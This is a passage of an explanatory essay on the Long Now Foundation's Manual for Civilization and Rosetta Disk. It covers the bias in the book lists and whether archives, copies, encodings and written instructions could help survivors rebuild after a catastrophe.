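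But Long Now said that no single list was meant to stand on its own, and Brand knew that others would contribute, so he may have left the practical books to people who owned more of them. Kelly supplied what Long Now called a "huge list" of books, many on appropriate technology, meaning simple tools that people can build and repair locally. George Dyson, a historian of technology, fills one end of his workshop with books on boat building and fabrication. The Long Now Foundation's *George Dyson’s Selections for the Manual for Civilization* suggests that his whole library could pass for a Manual by itself. The technical publisher Tim O'Reilly asked for books on slide rules, chemistry and how to make computers without a modern chip factory, and the foundation promised to acquire every book he named.

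Other contributors often shared Brand's taste for history. Stephenson's 15 entries are mostly history, with a navigation manual as the main practical exception. Three of them, Gibbon and both of Homer's epics, are also on Brand's list. Brian Eno's list of 20 titles shares another three with Brand's, and its closest match to a practical manual is a field guide to the wild plants of Britain and northern Europe. The lists overlap because Long Now invited its friends to contribute, and these well-read people had often read the same books.

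### Maria Popova's objection

Maria Popova, a Long Now member, ran the literary site Brain Pickings, now called The Marginalian. In her article there, *Stewart Brand's Reading List* (March 7, 2014), she wrote that only one of the 76 books on Brand's list was by a woman, one had a female co-author and one had a female editor. She regretted that a library for rebuilding human civilization hadn't got beyond "the hegemony of the white male slant".

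She missed one. Ostrom is the only woman on the list who is the sole author of a book, and Charlotte Trümpler edited a collection of aerial photographs of archaeological sites. Sara Ishikawa co-wrote *A Pattern Language*, and Phylis Morrison co-wrote *Powers of Ten*. That makes four books out of 76, or about 5%, which hardly weakens her point. Her remark about a white slant also holds up, since *The Epic of Gilgamesh* and Lao Tzu are the only original texts on the list from outside the Western tradition.

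Long Now immediately invited Popova to send her own list, and a week later she published *33 Books on How to Live* on The Marginalian. Women wrote or edited 22 of the 33 books. The women range from Sei Shonagon, a court lady in Japan around 1000, to the physicist Lisa Randall. Popova's list did not ease the shortage of practical books, and it made up less than 1% of the planned library.

Popova doubted that any list could solve the problem. She compared diversity to a Russian nesting doll. If a curator adds more women, someone can ask how many are Black, how many of those write in a language other than English, and so on. Readers can ask the same of subjects, such as wanting more drama from seventeenth-century Italy. This is a good reason not to expect a complete list, but it doesn't excuse a list with four women, and she didn't offer it as an excuse.

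Long Now had anticipated some of this. Rose described the resources in his 2010 post as "extremely biased" toward the English language, the United States and Western culture. Before The Interval opened, Long Now published a plan in which it admitted to a "western-centric viewpoint" and promised to seek submissions from as many cultures as possible. After the exchange with Popova, it called the bias "problematic" and proposed to reduce it by keeping the choice of books open to discussion.

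Rezabek defended the early collection on different grounds, arguing that a first version was bound to reflect its host organization and that the answer was for many communities to build their own. That seems fair for a reading room, but it is harder to reconcile with Long Now's description of the Manual as the books "most essential to sustain or rebuild civilization". The open discussion would also have to include a much wider range of people than had chosen the books so far. Long Now's launch post names 18 guest contributors, including Popova, and almost all are American or British.

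## Whether the disk and the library could help after a catastrophe

The Long Now Foundation makes large claims about catastrophe and then partly takes them back. While raising money for The Interval, it promised a library that could "help restart civilization", then said in the next sentence that it wasn't trying to be "apocalyptic or at all predictive". It later explained that restarting civilization was a "curatorial principle", a way to choose books and get people talking about what a civilization needs. By that standard, the Manual can succeed even if civilization never has to be rebuilt.

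The Long Now Foundation is less guarded about the disk, writing that it "isn't a great stretch" to imagine the disk as the key to rediscovering "valuable society sustaining knowledge". Elsewhere it calls the disk a "decoder ring" for anything we leave behind in writing.

An archive can help after a catastrophe only if at least one copy survives and somebody finds it, can read it, understands it and can act on it. These chances multiply, so an archive with a 70% chance of meeting each condition, given that it has met the earlier ones, has only a 17% chance of meeting all five.

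People would also need the two archives at different times. The Manual would be most useful to the first few generations of survivors, who could still read its books. The disk would become useful only once languages had changed or died out and nobody could read the old books.

### How many copies are enough?

Nobody knows the real chance that one copy of an archive would survive a catastrophe. If it were 10%, and each copy's survival were independent, the chance that at least one of n copies survives would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That gives 41% for five copies, about the number of full Rosetta Disks Long Now made in 2008. Ten copies give 65%, and a hundred give over 99.9%. If each copy had only a 1% chance, five copies would give about 5% and a hundred would give 63%. So the tens of thousands of disks that Kelly once hoped for would have made it much more likely that at least one survived.

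The arithmetic fails if one event can destroy all the copies. If a building has a 10% chance of surviving, a hundred copies inside it are no safer than one. Even when the copies are far apart, a large enough disaster could destroy them all. If the chance of such a disaster is 30%, the chance that at least one copy survives cannot exceed 70%, however many copies there are.

The disks are fairly well spread out, with one in Frankfurt and another in Colorado. The Manual's books are all in one room in San Francisco, which is prone to earthquakes, and the partial digital copy can't be read without a working computer.

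But if an earthquake destroyed the Manual, the main loss would be the selection, because other libraries own many of the same books. Luisa Rodriguez, who researched recovery from collapse under the supervision of the scientist and author Lewis Dartnell, counts 2.6 million libraries in the world. About 80,000 of them are in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. She thinks books in dry climates could last for centuries. Not all of those libraries are in the dry parts of their countries, and Rodriguez published her work as a rough draft, warning that some of it was probably wrong. But even if the figure of 80,000 is a hundred times too high, 800 libraries would be left.

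Harvard's president, James Conant, reached a similar conclusion after the Second World War. Rodriguez recounts that Conant asked the university's chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about microfilming the essential record of civilization and burying perhaps ten copies around the country. Metcalf drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes. The two men dropped the plan, partly because news of it might cause a panic and partly because they expected libraries in university towns to survive.

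### Finding a copy

The great archives of the ancient world mostly reached us by luck. Buszard-Welcher points out that the Rosetta Stone was one of many copies of a decree that stood in temples across Egypt. Builders later reused this copy in a fort, where Napoleon's soldiers came across it. The archives of the Hittites, an ancient people of what is now Turkey, lay in the ruins of their capital until Hugo Winckler excavated them in 1906.

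These are the successes, and we can't count the archives that nobody ever found. Similarly, Andreas Manz, who co-created a project to leave a record of humanity for a million years, says in Communications of the ACM's *The Forever Disc* that we picture our ancestors as cavemen because caves preserved their bones and paintings. They would probably rather have lived in a pleasant valley, he says.

A three-inch disk in a donor's house is easier to lose than a stone slab or a royal archive. But it is attractive, so people may keep it even if they don't know what it is for.

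The Manual is easy to find for anyone in San Francisco, but that might not include many of the people who need it. Survivors may live in small, isolated communities, cut off from global trade, according to Maher and Baum's *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe* (2013). A village in the Andes would get nothing from a library in California, even an intact one. Survivors could use only the copies within their reach, and most places on Earth currently have no copy of either archive nearby.

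### Layers of encoding

A layer of encoding is a step a reader must reverse to get from a stored object to its meaning. Buszard-Welcher counts only two layers on the Rosetta Stone, the language and the script. The stone also wore away gradually, and scholars could still use what was left, whereas a damaged digital file may become unreadable all at once.

She contrasts the stone with an imaginary archive in DNA. Somebody three thousand years from now finds the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" encoded in the genes of a revived passenger pigeon. The finder has to turn the four chemical letters of DNA into ones and zeros and guess that these stand for text. Decoding the text then requires Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, which would take up about 1,500 pages on paper. The decoded sentence is in English, which nobody speaks by then.

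| Object | What a reader has to do |
|---|---|
| Rosetta Stone, or a book in the Manual | Read the script and the language |
| Rosetta Disk | Magnify the page, then read the script and the language |
| Sentence in DNA | Sequence the DNA, turn it into bits and the bits into characters, then read the script and the language |
| Project Silica glass | Photograph each layer through a microscope, turn the images into symbols and the symbols into bits, correct errors, interpret the file, then read the script and the language |

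Project Silica, which Microsoft ran from 2017 to 2025, shows how much capacity an archive can gain in exchange for extra layers. A laser with extremely short pulses makes tiny marks in up to 301 layers inside a piece of glass 12 centimeters square and 2 millimeters thick. One piece can hold 4.84 terabytes, or about 2 million printed books, according to Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026), a press release about the team's paper in *Nature*. At 300 pages a book, that is more than 40,000 times as many pages as the Rosetta Disk holds.

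Reading the glass takes a microscope, which focuses on one layer at a time, and a machine-learning program, which works out the symbols from the images, according to Scientific American. The program has to allow for interference between neighboring marks. A finder without a computer might notice a pattern in the glass but couldn't read it. Someone could engrave instructions on the surface, as Long Now did with the spiral on its disk, but the instructions would have to explain how to build a computer.

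The team estimates that its marks would last more than 10,000 years even at 290 °C. It extrapolated this from tests at 440 °C and above and did not account for mechanical stress or chemical corrosion. The tests used borosilicate glass, which Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* describes as the material of kitchen cookware. A piece of borosilicate glass holds about 2 terabytes. The figure of 2 million books is for fused silica, which is purer and more expensive.

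Project Silica may not become a product either. Its research director, Black (2026), said in the talk *Project Silica* that the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial version. David Rosenthal, a digital preservation engineer, admires the technology but predicts in *Microsoft's Project Silica* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, that it will fail in the market because archives buy too little storage to make the lasers cheap.

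A lone survivor couldn't read the glass, which Microsoft designed for cloud companies with computers and staff. The Rosetta Disk stores only a tiny fraction as much, but a finder needs only a microscope to read it. People who have lost most of their technology might struggle to get even that. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek's single-lens microscopes of the seventeenth century magnified a few hundred times at best, and the 2008 disk needs at least 500. He could probably have read the wearable version, which needs only 100.

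### What would be left to decode?

Welcher explains the reason for the disk in How We Get To Next's *Above & Beyond*. All our books are in languages people speak today, and because all languages change, readers thousands of years from now will need help understanding them.

Most English speakers can't read the English of a thousand years ago, but good paper lasts only around five hundred years. By the time anyone needs the disk to read our books, most of them may have rotted. If people had kept recopying the books, they would probably have kept some knowledge of the language too. So the disk would be most useful for reading texts on something tougher than paper, or texts in a language whose readers died out quickly. A catastrophe could easily cause such a loss, especially among small languages, but those also have the fewest books to decode.

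A reader can also work out every word of a text and miss its point. Buszard-Welcher supposes that the finder of the pigeon also has a basic English dictionary and a short grammar. The finder might notice that the sentence uses every letter of the alphabet, but could not know that people once practiced typing with it. The finder might take it for a moral tale or a report about a fox and a dog. Buszard-Welcher says she has no solution to the problem of transmitting meaning, "and apparently neither does anyone else".

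The Hittite tablets are a more encouraging example. Scholars could already read the script, which the Hittites had borrowed from Babylonia, although the scribes' use of signs for whole Sumerian and Akkadian words made the spoken language harder to recover. The collection was also large and varied, and Buszard-Welcher thinks making an archive so is one of the best ways to keep it meaningful. It includes instructions for training racehorses, and people apparently still use the methods. So a written manual can preserve a practical skill for more than three thousand years, though its modern readers already knew how to handle horses and needed only the parts that were new to them.

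Buszard-Welcher thinks living use preserves meaning better than any archive does. Ishi, whose Yahi stories had puzzled her and her colleagues, was an expert archer. He taught archery to his doctor, Saxton Pope, who wrote a classic book on bow hunting and did a lot to popularize the sport. Many archers today probably practice skills that came down from Ishi.

### Can people rebuild from a book?

In *The Knowledge: How to Rebuild Our World from Scratch*, Dartnell, who also contributed a list to the Manual, argues that the disk and the library can help. He imagines a collapse caused by a pandemic, which would leave buildings, tools and scrap behind. As Rodriguez summarizes the book, a guide doesn't have to cover everything because a few basic processes make many others possible. For example, survivors can bake wood in a sealed metal container and condense the fumes to get acetic acid for pickling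 food, methanol for fuel and pitch for waterproofing. They can also use a crude kiln to make bricks for a better one.

Survivors could also skip steps by melting scrap metal instead of smelting ore, and by salvaging a precision screw, which took earlier engineers two or three centuries to perfect. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and many other people have since done the same. This is good evidence that amateurs can do a lot with written instructions, although, unlike survivors, these builders could buy a replacement for anything they broke.

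The main objection is that books leave out much of what skilled people know. People learn this tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, by practice and example, and written instructions don't fully convey it. Scientific American's *Doomsday* raises this objection to doomsday vaults in general, because science, medicine and engineering are partly oral traditions.

The best-known evidence comes from nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the bomb would in an important sense have been uninvented. They gave the Soviet program as an example in a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a drawing of the American bomb with its dimensions and a thorough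 account of the design. The Soviets had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, and they set out simply to copy the bomb, but it took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on that project.

The need for tacit knowledge was only part of the reason for these delays. The Soviets also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had wrecked. Both countries succeeded within years, even though an atomic bomb is about as hard a test as anyone could choose. Survivors who needed a few years of trial and error to get a forge working would still be far ahead of people who had to invent one.

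As a design student in London, Thomas Thwaites set out to recreate a £3.99 toaster from raw materials. According to Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites*, he spent nine months and £1,187.54, about 300 times the shop price, on what he called a "half-baked, handmade pastiche". He used only five materials, while the original had around a hundred, according to Dezeen.

He struggled to smelt iron. Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience* reports that he first followed a fifteenth-century method, using a chimney pot, hair dryers and a leaf blower, but the product shattered when he hammered it. He then consulted a professor of mineral processing and went through three microwave ovens before he had enough iron. In Make's *Smelting iron ore in a microwave* (2009), he credits a 2001 patent for the microwave method, but thinks the older method would probably have worked after a few more tries.

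Long Now lists the Toaster Project among the inspirations for the Manual, but it looks at least as much like a warning. Thwaites failed with the written method and succeeded only with an expert's help and a kitchen appliance, and survivors couldn't count on having either. But he worked mostly alone, on a project meant to question self-sufficiency, and survivors would have scrap iron for generations. A fairer test would give a group of beginners the Manual's practical books, a pile of scrap and a year.

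Tacit knowledge also matters much less for some subjects than for others. A few pages on germs might save more lives than a shelf of books on metalworking. It takes very little skill to boil drinking water, dig latrines away from wells, or treat severe diarrhea with sugar, salt and clean water. People lacked some of this knowledge for most of history, and many died as a result.

### How much would stored knowledge speed up recovery?

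Published research gives archives some support, most of it theoretical. Maher and Baum suggest that catastrophe-proof libraries, schools or "knowledge-banks" could help survivors cope with the loss of social memory. They offer this as an idea for planners and don't estimate how much it would help.

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated a thousand years of growth, collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures. One of the two settings that mattered most was the recovery fraction, the share of its original resources a society gets back after a collapse. In their authoritarian scenario, a society starts with 400 units of resources and uses 1.2 a year. After a collapse it gets back 15%, or 60 units, which lasts 50 years if no random disaster intervenes. Doubling the recovery fraction would extend that to 100 years.

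Blanco and colleagues associate a high recovery fraction with "strong institutional memory", but the same number also covers stored reserves and the recovery of nature, so the model can't be used to isolate the value of a library. A separate setting represents how much technology survives a collapse, but in their equations it doesn't affect how long a civilization stays active, which depends only on resources. They also assumed many of the values without data.

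Rodriguez guesses that what survivors could learn from books and ruins would make industrial society return 1.1 to 2 times as fast. That may be too low, since she counts faster population growth separately, and some of that growth would come from medical knowledge in books. It may also be too high, because written instructions didn't stop people from mostly losing the ability to build in concrete for centuries after Rome. Rodriguez acknowledges this loss, which happened while the Pantheon was still standing, but argues that we have books, an advantage the Romans lacked. The Roman architect Vitruvius had described how to make concrete, however, and his treatise survived.

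Her estimate covers all the books that survive anywhere. If thousands of ordinary libraries survived, the Manual would do little more than help people find the right book faster. It would matter much more if nearly everything else had burned, but then the San Francisco bar that holds it would be unlikely to have survived either.

Rodriguez expects a much larger boost, of 5 to 10 times, from surviving institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, though she calls this very speculative. If she is right, Brand's choice of so many books on history and government makes more sense. But institutions usually last because people keep practicing them, and few survivors would probably learn to run a court or a parliament from a history such as Gibbon's.
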